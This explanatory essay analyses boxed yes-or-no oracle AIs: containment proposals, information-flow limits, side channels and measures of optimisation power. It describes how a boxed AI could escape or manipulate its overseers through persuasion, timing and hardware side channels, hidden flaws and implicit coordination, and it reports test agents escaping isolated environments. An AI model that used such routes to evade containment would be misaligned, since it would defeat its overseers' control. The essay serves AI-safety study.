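# How much harm a boxed AI can do through yes-or-no answers, and how the risk grows with repeated questions

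## Boxed question-answering AI and the proposal to allow only one bit

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI that is only allowed to answer questions. A box is the physical and software confinement around it, meant to make the answer the oracle's only effect on the world. Both ideas come from people who feared that the first very capable AI might be an unfriendly AI, the older literature's term for a powerful AI whose goals, if achieved, would be disastrous for people. They hoped to get some use out of such an AI without letting it act directly on the world. In the most restricted version, the oracle may answer only yes or no. This version rests on the claim that one yes-or-no answer gives even a hostile oracle at most one bit of optimisation, so it can at most double the probability of the outcome it wants, compared with letting a fair coin choose the answer.

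### Why people wanted an oracle

In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute described an oracle as a confined AI with no physical manipulators, which people can reach only through text messages. He contrasted it with two more obviously dangerous machines, the genie, which carries out its owner's wishes, and the sovereign, which acts on its own goals. His box is deliberately crude, because an AI might conceivably hack an advanced electronic lock but cannot break down a wall without limbs. The box might be a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals) containing inert gas or a vacuum, with no moving parts for the AI to control, surrounded by explosives and enclosed in a concrete bunker. The forum post *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence) quotes a broader definition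 that also covers software, in which a boxed system has only "extremely restricted manipulable channels of causal interaction with the outside universe".

Part of the appeal of an oracle was practical. In an early mailing-list message headed *Re: Passive AI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that a wise user could ask an oracle how to make the later steps safer. An unwise user might ask something dangerous, but would presumably have built a world-changing AI directly if no oracle had been available. Bostrom also thought it might be easier to persuade people to ask a few wise questions first than to persuade them to build a friendly AI outright.

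Armstrong also argued that libertarians, communists, religious groups and environmentalists would each want an autonomous AI to have their own values, which would take an enormous amount of description to specify. They could all agree, however, that a safe oracle is one that stays in the box and answers accurately. He concluded that a safe oracle is strictly easier to build than a safe autonomous AI, perhaps by many orders of magnitude.

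That conclusion assumes that "stays in the box and answers accurately" is simple to build into a machine, an assumption Eliezer Yudkowsky had attacked in his 2008 essay *Dreams of Friendliness*. He wrote that people who reinvent the oracle usually begin by suggesting that it would need no goals at all, because it would "just answer questions". He replied that the machine must find, out of all possible strings of text, the very few that answer the question well. To do so, it must choose what to learn, which methods to try and how to improve its own code, all of which is goal-directed work. People overlook this work because, when someone asks the time and gets "7:30", they don't notice the watch, the turn of the head or the wish to be helpful that produced the answer.

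An AI's goal of answering questions can go wrong like any other goal. Yudkowsky's example is a universe filled with tiny users who ask tiny questions and receive quick answers that take little computation. The LessWrong entry *Oracle AI* describes an oracle that turns all the matter outside its box into computing hardware to make its answers more accurate.

Ordering the machine to affect the world only through its answers does not help either. Even a spinning hard drive moves nearby objects very slightly through gravity. If the machine treats any such effect as infinitely bad, all its options are infinitely bad and its behaviour is undefined. Yudkowsky concluded that building an oracle that works as its designers imagine means solving a large part of the problem they had hoped to avoid, not that it is impossible.

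This is a strong objection to trusting an oracle just because it is an oracle, but it is much weaker against a plan that assumes the worst about the oracle's goals and relies on limiting its output.

### Why free-text answers looked dangerous

The first worry was persuasion. Yudkowsky ran a series of role-plays in which he played a boxed AI and another person played the gatekeeper, who would receive 10 dollars for not letting him out. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* reports that he persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out in three of five games. Five informal games for small stakes are thin evidence, but both players were human, and Armstrong argued that a superintelligent oracle would be far more persuasive. It could offer a gatekeeper an end to poverty and disease, find each person's weak spot, or set rival institutions against each other. It could also supply brilliant technology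 with a hidden flaw, or make itself so useful that nobody dared to switch it off.

Accepting only answers that a program can check is not enough to make a boxed AI safe, as Paul Christiano showed in his 2010 post *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* A valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, could still contain an encoded threat to its reader. A program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies might also be a destructive AI. A commenter under the post described the danger as correct information with "all of its degrees of freedom besides correctness optimized against you". Checking removes the wrong answers, but the oracle can still choose among the right ones, and a hostile oracle will choose the one that serves its own ends.

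Bits measure the size of that freedom. One bit is the information needed to single out one of two equally likely possibilities, and k bits single out one of 2^k such possibilities. In the game of twenty questions, each answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question halves the remaining candidates, so 20 answers can single out one item among 2^20, or 1,048,576.

Suppose an oracle has found eight equally good cures for a disease and may name one. Its choice carries three bits that have nothing to do with whether the cure works. A page of text can carry far more. If the page holds 2,000 characters from an alphabet of 32 symbols, each character can carry five bits and the page 10,000, so there are 2^10,000 possible pages. No reviewer could consider more than a tiny fraction of them in advance. A single bit allows only two messages, and a careful person can think through what would follow from each.

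### The hostile genie and its filter

Christiano reached the one-bit proposal through a fable. A genie far cleverer than all human scientists together hates humanity. It is trapped in a bottle and can communicate only through a filter that its owner controls. The owner can destroy the genie or free it into another world, from which it cannot affect ours. Christiano stipulates that the genie cares more about being freed than about harming anyone.

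The owner sets a problem whose solution a program can check, such as finding a proof of a given theorem. The genie gives its proof to the filter, which checks it, discards the text and reports only success or failure, always at the same moment so that the timing reveals nothing. The owner frees the genie if the filter reports success and destroys the genie if it reports failure. In Christiano's real-world version, the genie is an AI that only wants its designers to press a reward button before they press a punishment button. He also described how to build a long answer from many such reports.

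A genie in this position can easily cause a false "failure" report by withholding a proof, but it cannot cause a false "success" report, because the filter reports success only when it has a valid proof. Christiano's incentives were meant to prevent the genie from withholding proofs, but his readers pointed out that many genies in the same situation might coordinate without communicating, by each predicting how the others will reason. Each might accept its punishment for the sake of a later escape that benefits them all.

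Defenders of the scheme answered that a genie that ranks its own release above everything else has nothing to gain from such a bargain. Christiano at first conceded only that he could not prove how a rational agent would respond to the incentives, but he later added a note that the scheme does not work at all. He had never recommended boxing. He studied it because people may have little control over when dangerous AI becomes possible, and because he thought it was good practice for designing systems that are inherently safe.

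His retraction concerns the genie's honesty. For a single question, the one-bit claim depends only on the number of possible reports, and even a lying genie behind the filter has only two to choose between.

### Two designs with reward rules

Armstrong brought the idea of a narrow output into the academic literature, in the 2013 paper and in a longer one with Anders Sandberg and Bostrom. He suggested limiting an oracle to three answers, "yes", "no" and "undetermined", and expected that this would make successful manipulation take considerably longer. He acknowledged that each additional question or answer option gives the oracle another chance to pass a secret message. Letting it state a probability to three figures gives it about a thousand options, or ten bits, per answer. Even an oracle that never escapes might push human development in a direction it chooses through the content of its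 answers.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) later proposed two specific designs, starting from a deliberately pessimistic model. The oracle can choose any of n ordinary outputs or one further output, e, that eventually leads to its release. Release earns it the highest possible reward, so any intelligent oracle will choose e. A designer can respond by removing e from the available outputs or by making it worthless to the oracle.

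The low-bandwidth oracle takes e off the menu. It must choose its answer from a short list, L, that its users have fixed in advance and believe to be harmless. Armstrong and O'Rourke's example is a list of companies and the question of which one's shares will do best over the coming week. At the end of the week the oracle receives

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies on the list and r(o) is the final rank of the company it named. With 1,000 companies, naming the best performer earns 1, naming the worst earns 0, and naming the 500th earns about 0.5. If the list has only two entries, the rule shrinks to 1 for the better choice and 0 for the other.

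The reward must also be episodic, meaning that the oracle should care only about the current question. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are harmless one at a time but dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke treat the yes-or-no oracle as the extreme case of this design and call it "highly unlikely" that either answer would lead to its release. They offer no proof of this judgement, which is about two particular messages.

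People read a low-bandwidth oracle's answer, so the answer can bring about what it predicts. If investors hear that a share will rise, they may buy it and make it rise. The worst questions for this design are those where naming an otherwise unlikely outcome is enough to make it likely.

The counterfactual oracle makes e worthless. Usually the system switches the oracle off with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally, with some small probability, an "erasure" happens: nobody ever sees the answer, and an automatic process waits for the true result and scores the oracle against it. If F is the quantity in question and o is the oracle's answer, the reward is

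R = I_E × S(F, o), for example with S(F, o) = −(F − o)²,

where I_E equals 1 if the erasure E happens and 0 if it does not. Write m for the average value of F in the cases where nobody reads the answer. The expected reward then comes to

P(E) × [−Var(F | E) − (m − o)²].

The oracle's answer cannot affect the variance term, because nobody reads the answer in those cases, so the oracle does best by setting o = m. It would gain nothing from an answer that persuaded a reader to let it out, because the reward is fixed at zero whenever someone reads the answer.

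Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a small neural network that learned to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the forecast was erased and nobody saw it, company number i earned 26 − i. When the forecast was public, the company earned 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would otherwise have made 6 made 7.8 if the public forecast was 6. As the theory predicts, the network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but stayed well above zero on public ones, because it had learned to forecast what profits would be if nobody saw the forecast. A network that small could not have schemed, so the experiment illustrates the arithmetic but does not test safety.

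A counterfactual oracle may write answers of any length, which makes it much more useful than a yes-or-no machine, but its users must be sure that it pursues the reward they specified. A commenter on Armstrong's 2019 post *Contest*, which offered $1,000 for good questions to put to either kind of oracle, doubted that training could ensure this, because most trained systems with goals of their own would have goals that extend beyond the cases in which their answers are erased.

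Another commenter found a danger that remains even if the oracle's motives are exactly as specified. Suppose people promise to write a helpful message to their past selves in a week if the oracle's answer is erased, and they ask the oracle to predict that message. If an unfriendly AI takes over during that week, it can write the message itself, and the oracle's accurate prediction will deliver it to people in the present. The low-bandwidth oracle has a milder form of this problem, because it can still steer people away from a choice that would have stopped the takeover.

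Of the arrangements discussed here, only the yes-or-no oracle has a safety argument that doesn't depend on the oracle's motives, so it is worth working out exactly how much harm one answer can do. This can be measured in bits of optimisation power, a unit already used informally in the contest. One of Armstrong's sample questions was which of his friends would surprise him most in the next fortnight. He judged the risk small because his list of friends was short, which gave the oracle only "three bits or so of optimisation power".

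Today's commercial AI systems have no such restriction. They write long texts, run code and operate other software, so a single reply can carry thousands of bits, and some outputs affect the world without anyone reading them first. The one-bit claim applies only when someone deliberately accepts just a yes or a no from a capable system.

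## What counts as a one-bit answer

An oracle told to answer yes or no has a third option, which is to say nothing. Anyone waiting for the answer can tell silence from a yes or a no, and may react to it differently. The amount of information an answer can carry therefore depends on how many outcomes people or machines outside the box can tell apart, regardless of what the designers intended. If the oracle can choose among N such outcomes, its answer can carry log₂ N bits. Two outcomes give exactly one bit, and three give log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

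Timing adds far more than silence does. Suppose the oracle may reply at any moment within ten minutes, and someone records the second the reply arrives. The oracle can then choose among 600 seconds and two words, which makes 1,200 outcomes, or about 10.2 bits, more than nine of which come from the timing. If a log file records the time to the millisecond, there are 1.2 million outcomes, or about 20.2 bits. The limit depends on the most precise clock outside the box, so a designer who counts only words can greatly underestimate it.

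The timing of an answer can influence people even if nobody is decoding a secret message in it. People may take a yes after five seconds as confident and a yes after nine and a half minutes as a sign of difficulty, and act on that impression. If the reply arrives after the senior engineer has gone home, someone else may read it. An oracle that can predict these effects can choose when to answer to take advantage of them.

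### A fixed reporting time and a filter that checks the proof

In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Paul Christiano suggested that the filter around a hostile genie should accept messages only during, say, the first ten minutes and report at exactly ten minutes, so that the genie can't choose when the report comes. When a commenter asked whether a genie with no answer might stall for as long as possible, Christiano replied that the fixed interval already covered that case.

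The rule also covers silence. The filter reports failure whether the AI sends a faulty proof, sends nonsense or sends nothing. This reduces 1,201 possible outcomes (the 1,200 above, plus never replying) to two. For this to work, the filter must control the clock, and the AI must have no way to delay it or speed it up.

The filter also checks the proof itself, so a genie without a valid proof gets a "no" whatever it sends and cannot influence the report. The genie can therefore convey at most one bit, and only when it has a valid proof and can choose whether to submit it.

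Few questions have answers that a program can check in this way. For example, no program can verify today that a company's shares will rise next month, so a filter could only relay the oracle's claim, and the oracle would be free to say yes or no. Its answer would still carry at most one bit, but the user would have no reason to believe a yes.

Several readers doubted that any filter could withstand a much cleverer opponent. One argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that a clever enough AI would always find an input that subverts the checker. Under that theorem, any consistent formal system that can express basic arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Christiano and others answered that the theorem limits programs that search for proofs, while a checker has the simple task of confirming that each line of a finished proof follows from earlier ones.

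Ordinary programming mistakes are a better reason to worry. A commenter said the standard for very good code is about one error in 10,000 lines, so even a small checker might contain one. A mistake that lets a bad proof through would produce a false yes, which harms the user but still leaves only two possible reports. The one-bit premise is threatened much more by a mistake that lets the genie's text take over the reporting machine, because that could allow any number of possible reports.

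Christiano's scheme also has a faster version, which shows why the length of an answer is a poor guide to its danger. In its last step the filter releases an entire proof, possibly a very long one. He thought this safe only if the earlier steps had piled up enough random extra conditions that just one text the genie could find would pass. With one possible text the genie has nothing to choose, and the proof carries zero bits of its preference however many pages it fills. (The genie could still withhold it, which brings back the familiar single bit.)

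### Why to count outputs instead of averaging them

Computer scientists have a field for questions of this kind, called quantitative information flow, which measures how much a program's visible output reveals about a secret it holds. For a long time the usual measure was Claude Shannon's, which gives the average number of bits an output conveys. If the possible outputs have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and the secret fully determines the output, the average is

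H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, argued that this average is a poor guide to security. He proposed instead measuring how much the output improves an attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try.

Take a secret number from 1 to 8, all equally likely. Without help, an attacker guesses it with probability 1/8. Now let a program reveal whether the number is 8. One time in eight it says yes, and the attacker is certain to guess right. Seven times in eight it says no, and the attacker picks one of the seven remaining numbers. The overall chance of success is

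1/8 × 1 + 7/8 × 1/7 = 2/8,

twice what it was before. Shannon's measure gives only 0.54 bits for this program, because the answer is usually no and a no is not very informative. A program that reveals whether the number is above 4 has a Shannon measure of a full bit, yet it improves the attacker's chance by exactly the same factor.

The factor is two both times because there are two outputs. For each output, the attacker's best single guess is right for one of the secrets that could have produced it. With |L| possible outputs and |H| equally likely secrets, the attacker therefore succeeds for |L| secrets out of |H|. The chance of success rises from 1/|H| to |L|/|H|, and Smith's measure of the leak is the logarithm of the ratio:

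log₂ [ (|L|/|H|) / (1/|H|) ] = log₂ |L|.

The formula depends only on the number of outputs, not on the secret. Smith proved this for programs that don't use randomness, when all secrets are equally likely.

The two measures can rank programs in opposite orders. In one of Smith's comparisons, applied here to a 64-bit secret, the first program prints the whole secret if its last three bits are all zero and otherwise prints the number 1. The second always prints the last nine bits. The first leaks about 8.2 bits by Shannon's average and the second leaks nine, so the first looks slightly safer. But an attacker who watches the first program learns the whole secret one time in eight, while an attacker who watches the second always has 55 bits left to guess. Counting outputs gives about 61 bits for the first and nine for the second, which reflects the danger much better.

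A password check is the case most like a yes-or-no oracle. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) considers a program that tests one guess against a random 64-bit password. The answer is almost certainly no, so the average leak is about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits. If the password's probabilities make yes and no equally likely, the same program leaks one bit. The program's channel capacity is its greatest average leak over all possible probabilities, which *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) gives as the logarithm of the number of possible outputs.

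With a hostile oracle, this maximum is the right figure to use, because the oracle itself decides how often to say yes. If it has said no to 99 questions in every 100, Shannon's formula gives 0.08 bits per answer, and an engineer might conclude that the channel was nearly closed. But the oracle may have been answering routinely while it waited for the question on which a yes would serve it, and it can still choose either answer to that question. Mestel (2019) explains in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* that Shannon's average suits a channel that people use very many times, but is misleading when an attacker needs only one output or a few.

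Smith's adversary is the person reading the output, whereas here it is the oracle sending it. The counting argument still holds, because the oracle's wishes can affect the outside world only through outputs that can be told apart there. The argument also doesn't depend on scoring a single correct guess. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) describes the worst case of Smith's measure as the most robust estimate of a leak, because no other assumption about what the attacker wants, or how likely each secret was beforehand, gives a larger estimate. This is useful here because nobody knows what the oracle wants. Mestel also covers systems in which both sides make choices, as operators do when they pick a question. If such a system involves no randomness, the worst case is still found by counting the outputs the observer could see once the observer's own choices are fixed. Randomness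 in the channel can only lower the figure, which is why some proposals deliberately add noise to the answer.

Measuring a leak with a single number leaves out some information. Smith compared his first program with one that always reveals all but the last three bits of the secret. Both leak about 61 bits by his measure, but the first sometimes reveals the whole secret and the second never does. He thought it hard to say which was worse without knowing more about the attack. Counting an oracle's possible outputs has the same limitation. The count gives an upper limit on how much the oracle can choose, and that limit is one bit for both "Is this number prime?" and "Should we evacuate the city?"

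### The confinement problem and side channels

This arithmetic assumes that someone has found every output. Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) explained why that is hard, decades before anyone applied the idea to AI. Lampson imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. He called this the confinement problem.

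Forbidding the program to send messages or write files still leaves it ways to leak information. The owner has to receive a bill for the service, and the program can encode information in the amount. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of the bill might cut this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but cutting it to zero would take much more. The program can also vary how heavily it loads the computer, and another program can detect the slowdown. Lampson called paths like this last one, which nobody built to carry information, covert channels. In AI boxing they are called side channels, a term for any influence on the outside world other than the content of the permitted answer.

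Lampson's remedy, which he called masking, was to let the customer decide in advance what goes into each such channel and have the operating system enforce the decision, slowing the program down if necessary. Christiano's fixed reporting time applies masking to timing, because the operators, not the oracle, decide when the report comes. Where masking was impractical, Lampson suggested accepting some leakage and limiting its rate. Adding noise to a channel does not stop a program from leaking information, because the program can encode its message to get through reliably however weak the signal is, though perhaps very slowly.

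Steven Lipner replied to Lampson in 1975. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he judged that closing covert channels would carry a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty" and that timing was the hardest part. The system would have to give each program a virtual time that depended only on that program's activity, and Lipner was unsure this was possible because users also have a sense of time outside the system. The penalty was a serious objection for a shared computer in 1975, but people who consult a possibly hostile oracle can much more easily tolerate a ten-minute wait for one word.

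Yampolskiy applied the confinement problem to AI in *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011). In slides for a talk, Babcock cites him for the strictest remedy, "information-theoretic containment", which means asking the AI only a few multiple-choice questions. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) agree that such a limit would stop an AI from talking its way out, but they class it as heavy containment because it would make the AI far less useful and much harder to study.

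Limiting an AI to yes-or-no answers does not stop information from escaping through its hardware. A computer's power use, heat and radio emissions vary with what it computes, and a capable program might influence them deliberately. Some patterns of computation can cause hardware faults that corrupt memory. Data left on a disk can survive from one test to the next and connect answers that were supposed to be separate. Disconnecting the machine from the internet removes the most obvious route, but Babcock and his co-authors point out that it does not protect the test hardware or the records of the test. Each uncontrolled channel multiplies the number of different messages an answer can carry. If an outside meter can distinguish eight levels of power use that the oracle controls, each yes or no comes with one of eight readings. There are then sixteen possible combinations, so the answer carries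 four bits instead of one.

Human curiosity can also open a channel. After an unexpected refusal, operators may wonder whether the oracle failed or declined because the answer mattered. If they read the error logs to find out, they accept a long message from the machine instead of a short one. Babcock and colleagues advise that, once an AI passes some level of intelligence, people should handle even its log files and performance figures with great care. With Christiano's filter, the disciplined response to a failure is to record a no and look at nothing else, which is hard for engineers whose expensive system has just failed for no visible reason.

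Christiano tried to deal with all the physical side channels at once in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, a companion to his post about the genie. He proposed running the AI under fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. If the hardware's heat or radiation revealed anything about what the AI was computing, someone could use those signals to break the encryption, which cryptographers believe to be infeasible. At the end, the operators would decrypt a single bit showing whether the output had passed an automatic check. Christiano warned that computations involving the secret key might leak it, and that the known methods were very inefficient. When he later gave up on the genie scheme, he said this earlier post had "held up surprisingly well".

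Controlling what goes into the box is a separate and perhaps easier task. The forum post *Side-channels* accepts the common advice that side channels are inevitable, but argues that designers can still prevent a program from learning particular facts about the outside world. They would have to choose its training data with great care and deny it a clock, a network connection and any source of randomness. An oracle that knew nothing about human psychology would find it harder to predict which answer would do the most damage, although it could still choose between yes and no.

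None of these measures removes Lampson's basic difficulty. He thought there was probably no rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Later experience with software has not been encouraging. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, found that every major product they examined for isolating untrusted programs had had critical flaws discovered in the previous two years. They listed the limits of provably secure communication with a contained AI among the open questions.

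In July and August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents under test had reached other organisations' systems from environments that were meant to be isolated. Unlike a yes-or-no oracle, those agents could run code and use tools. The claim that one answer can at most double the risk holds only if the answer is all that gets out. The incidents do not change the arithmetic of two outputs behind that claim, but they make it harder to assume that a box will work as designed. If operators think their box has a one-percent chance of failing, limiting the oracle to a single bit cannot guarantee a risk below one percent.

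## What counts as one bit of optimisation

The number of outputs a box allows is the number of messages an oracle can choose between. It doesn't measure how far that choice can push the world towards the oracle's goals, which requires a second unit, the bit of optimisation. This unit has several definitions, and the one-bit claim is true under only some of them.

### Yudkowsky's measure

Yudkowsky proposed the original definition in his 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power*. List everything that could happen and rank it from best to worst by the preferences of whoever is doing the steering. Then take the outcome that came about and work out what share of the possibilities are at least as good. The optimisation power, in bits, is

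OP(x) = log₂ (1 / share of outcomes at least as good as x).

Suppose a machine can set ten switches, which gives 1,024 combinations, and its owner ranks them from best to worst. If the machine finds the best one, the share of combinations ranked at least that high is 1/1,024, and the score is 10 bits. The second-best combination scores 9 bits, and the one halfway down the list scores 1. The score depends on this share, not on the length of the list, so an outcome ranked 1,024th out of 1,048,576 also scores 10 bits.

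Yudkowsky used a logarithm because the raw improbabilities are enormous. Someone shuffling letters at random would need far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

### The choice of baseline

The "share of outcomes" depends on how they are counted. Yudkowsky explained his figure as a degree of surprise, meaning how improbable such a good result would have been without an optimiser. Calculating this requires a probability for each outcome in the optimiser's absence. The 2023 survey *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses a default distribution for this, which can represent what people expect to happen if the agent does nothing.

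The score can depend heavily on the default. In the discussion under the survey, one contributor imagined a robot that tidies a room. If the room had only a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, the robot's success scores 11 bits. If a flatmate would have tidied the room half the time, the same success scores one bit. Counting the two possible states, tidy and untidy, gives one bit whatever the default.

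Counting outcomes can also greatly overstate optimisation. Another commenter imagined a list with one outcome in which the laws of physics continue to hold and a vast number in which they break in different ways. Anything that prefers the first outcome then looks like a powerful optimiser, although it has done nothing.

The baseline describes the room without the robot, so knowing more about the robot does not change it. This was the reply to some readers who were uneasy that the baseline is a subjective probability. They thought it odd that the robot would stop being an optimiser if an observer knew exactly what it would do and so was not surprised by a tidy room. A controlled experiment can replace the hypothetical comparison by testing the same messy room once with the robot and once without.

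The corresponding experiment for a yes-or-no oracle keeps the question, the people and their plans the same, but lets a fair coin answer. This baseline also addresses an objection to the one-bit claim. A commenter imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. They are equally easy to press, yet pressing the first scores an astronomical number of bits when the result is compared with all possible worlds. By that measure, a single yes could also be worth thousands of bits. But most of the achievement belongs to whoever built the buttons. Once they exist, a coin would choose the better one half the time, so choosing it deliberately is worth one bit.

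A coin is a convenient baseline, but letting a coin answer can be much riskier than having no oracle. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) measures an adviser's power against what people would have done without advice. Suppose a laboratory runs a 0.1% risk of disaster if it never consults an oracle. It would start a dangerous experiment on hearing a yes, so the risk is 10% if a coin answers. A hostile oracle that doubles this risk brings it to 20%, which is 200 times the risk of not asking.

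### From a score to a probability

To turn the score into a statement about risk, fix a target before anything happens, such as a catastrophe of some particular kind. Let q be its probability under the baseline and q′ its probability with the optimiser at work. The optimiser has then applied

k = log₂ (q′ / q)

bits towards that target, or, the other way round, q′ = 2^k × q. Each bit doubles the chance. If the target starts at 1 in 1,024, one bit makes it 1 in 512, three bits make it 1 in 128, and ten bits make it certain, after which there is nothing left to gain. Yudkowsky's formula gives the same number in the case where the optimiser makes the target certain.

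The two versions treat luck differently. Suppose we pick one of eight ranked outcomes by rolling an eight-sided die. The average score by Yudkowsky's formula is about 1.09 bits, because the roll sometimes picks an outcome near the top, although nothing steers it there. The probability version gives zero, since the die makes no outcome more likely than it already was. Oberman requires any measure of power to capture "steering, not luck" and to give exactly zero to an adviser whose messages have no effect. Yudkowsky's formula fails both conditions, which the probability version meets.

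The two versions agree quite well, however, if the raw score is compared with the baseline's own average. An optimiser that can at most double the probability of any outcome does best by moving all the probability into the top half of the ranking. With eight outcomes, this raises the average score from 1.09 bits to 1.85. With a very long ranking and no ties, it raises the average from 1.44 to 2.44, an improvement of one bit. Yudkowsky's measure therefore supports the one-bit claim, provided that the bit is measured as an improvement over the coin.

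Yudkowsky conceded that for most real problems nobody can calculate an exact optimisation power. A limit on the ratio q′/q is easier to establish, because it can hold even if nobody knows q. If the limit holds for every possible target, nobody needs to know the oracle's target either.

### Bits of information and the size of the consequences

A one-bit answer can apply less than one bit of optimisation. If nobody acts on the reply to "Is 91 prime?", it applies none. Suppose a yes would lead to a 50% chance of disaster and a no to a 25% chance. Choosing the answer by coin flip would give a 37.5% chance overall, so an oracle that says yes multiplies the risk by 4/3, which is about 0.42 bits of optimisation.

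The information going into the oracle is also a separate quantity. An oracle that has read a whole library has taken in billions of bits, but it can still only answer yes or no.

Bits of optimisation also don't measure how much is at stake. Yudkowsky described a single switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed, when nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it to the right setting takes one bit of optimisation, and physically need produce only one bit of entropy, perhaps as a photon of waste heat. Finding the best of 1,024 wallpaper patterns takes ten bits, although much less depends on the choice. A one-bit limit restricts how much the oracle can change the odds of a disaster, however large the disaster is.

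### A million-bit channel with a 50-bit lock

People who read an oracle's yes-or-no answer observe one bit, and they may be able to do a great deal with it. In 2023 the researcher John Wentworth asked, more generally, whether an agent that observes one more bit about its surroundings can gain more than one bit of optimisation.

Wentworth started from a simple case, which works like a lamp wired to two switches. The lamp lights if exactly one switch is up. The agent controls one switch, and a coin flip has already set the other. If the agent can't see the other switch, it has no control over the lamp, which will be on half the time whatever the agent does. If it can see the switch, it can choose whether the lamp is on. Observing one bit therefore gives the agent one bit of control, and Wentworth conjectured that no agent can gain more than one bit of control per bit observed.

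To make the conjecture precise, he measured control by channel capacity. The agent receives a random goal and acts, and the measure is how much an onlooker could learn about the goal from the result. The onlooker could learn up to a million bits if the agent can set a million switches as it likes, but nothing if the agent controls nothing.

The conjecture turned out to be false. A counterexample is a channel that can carry a million-bit message but has a random 50-bit password. The sender submits a message with a guess at the password, and the channel outputs the message if the guess is right and a zero if it is wrong. A sender who doesn't know the password gets through about once in 1.1 quadrillion attempts, so the channel carries roughly a billionth of a bit on average. A sender who knows it can send the full million bits, so 50 bits of observation have added about a million bits of control.

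A single bit is enough to break the rule. With a one-bit password, a guesser gets through half the time and sends about 500,000 bits on average, while someone who knows the password sends a million bits.

One commenter thought the example was artificial, because the world as a whole does not behave like a lock, and if it did, a short formula could work magic. Another answered that small pieces of knowledge often have huge effects. Someone who knows which catalyst makes ammonia efficiently can produce a lot of food or bombs. Bank passwords and nuclear codes are locks in the ordinary sense. In all these cases, something already in place, whether man-made or natural, lets a short key set off a large effect.

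The counterexample doesn't refute the one-bit claim, because it concerns the average number of bits of control, while the claim concerns the probability of a target. For any target, such as a particular text coming out of the channel, a sender without the password can submit that text with a random guess at the password, and succeeds with probability 2^−50. A sender with the password always succeeds. The password therefore multiplies the chance of success by 2^50, which is fifty bits of optimisation for fifty bits observed. The gain can't be larger, because the uninformed sender can always guess.

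The missing million bits come from the ability to write the message, which the sender had before learning the password. If both the text and the guess were random, the target text would come out with probability 2^−1,000,050. Of those 1,000,050 bits, a million come from being able to write the message and fifty from knowing the password. Wentworth's measure counts almost none of the writing ability while the lock is shut and all of it once the lock opens, so the whole million appears to come from the password.

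An oracle may face the same kind of lock. Suppose its operators have decided to connect it to the internet if it answers yes. After a yes, the oracle can write without limit to anyone, so its expected control over the world rises enormously. Yet its chance of being connected has only doubled, from the 50% it would have if a coin flip chose the answer. The danger comes from the operators' decision to connect it on a yes, which would make even a random answer dangerous.

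### Limits on reducing entropy

An older result seems at first to say that Wentworth's conjecture was right. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, studied how far a controller can reduce the entropy of a system, which is the uncertainty about its state, measured in bits. They showed that each bit of information the controller gathers can remove at most one bit of entropy beyond what it could have removed without looking. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gives the theorem in a form that can be written as

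ΔH ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

Here ΔH is the reduction in entropy, I(X; C) is the information the controller has about the initial state, and ΔH_open is the largest reduction a blind controller could achieve from any starting distribution.

The locked channel does not contradict the theorem because the theorem's baseline allows "any starting distribution". That includes distributions in which the password is always the same. A blind controller can open the lock in those cases, so the baseline already includes the million bits.

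A small game shows how differently entropy and probability behave. A computer picks a random string of five binary digits, and the player submits a string too. If the two match, the computer prints 00000. Otherwise it prints its own string. The player wants the printed string to be as predictable as possible. Without seeing any of the computer's digits, the player can reduce the printed string's entropy from 5 bits to 4.94. Seeing one digit before submitting lets the player reduce it to 4.85, seeing four to 2.83, and seeing all five to zero. The fifth digit alone removes 2.83 bits, so the theorem limits the total reduction but not how much each extra digit adds. The chance of a match doubles with each digit seen, from 1/32 with none to 1 with all five.

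*Proof Explained*, a walk through the mathematics, uses the theorem to test whether a controller has information about its surroundings. It must have some if it reduces entropy by more than any blind controller could. But entropy is the wrong measure of risk, because it doesn't depend on which outcome becomes more likely. If an oracle raises the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 2%, it doubles the risk, and the entropy of "catastrophe or not" rises from 0.08 bits to 0.14. A measure based on reducing entropy would therefore give the oracle a negative score.

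### Rival measures

Many later attempts to define optimisation began from a complaint about Yudkowsky's ranking. Coming second out of three seems more impressive if second place is nearly as good as first than if it is barely better than last, but the ranking is the same in both cases. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore tried to include utilities, numbers that express how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another.

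The survey's first measure was based on the share of default expected utility, counted upwards from the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. If three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 10 and 20, reaching the best one scores about 0.58 bits. Adding a fourth outcome that is worth minus a million and cannot happen raises the score for the same achievement to about 1.58 bits. The survey dropped the measure because it depends on the worst outcome in this way.

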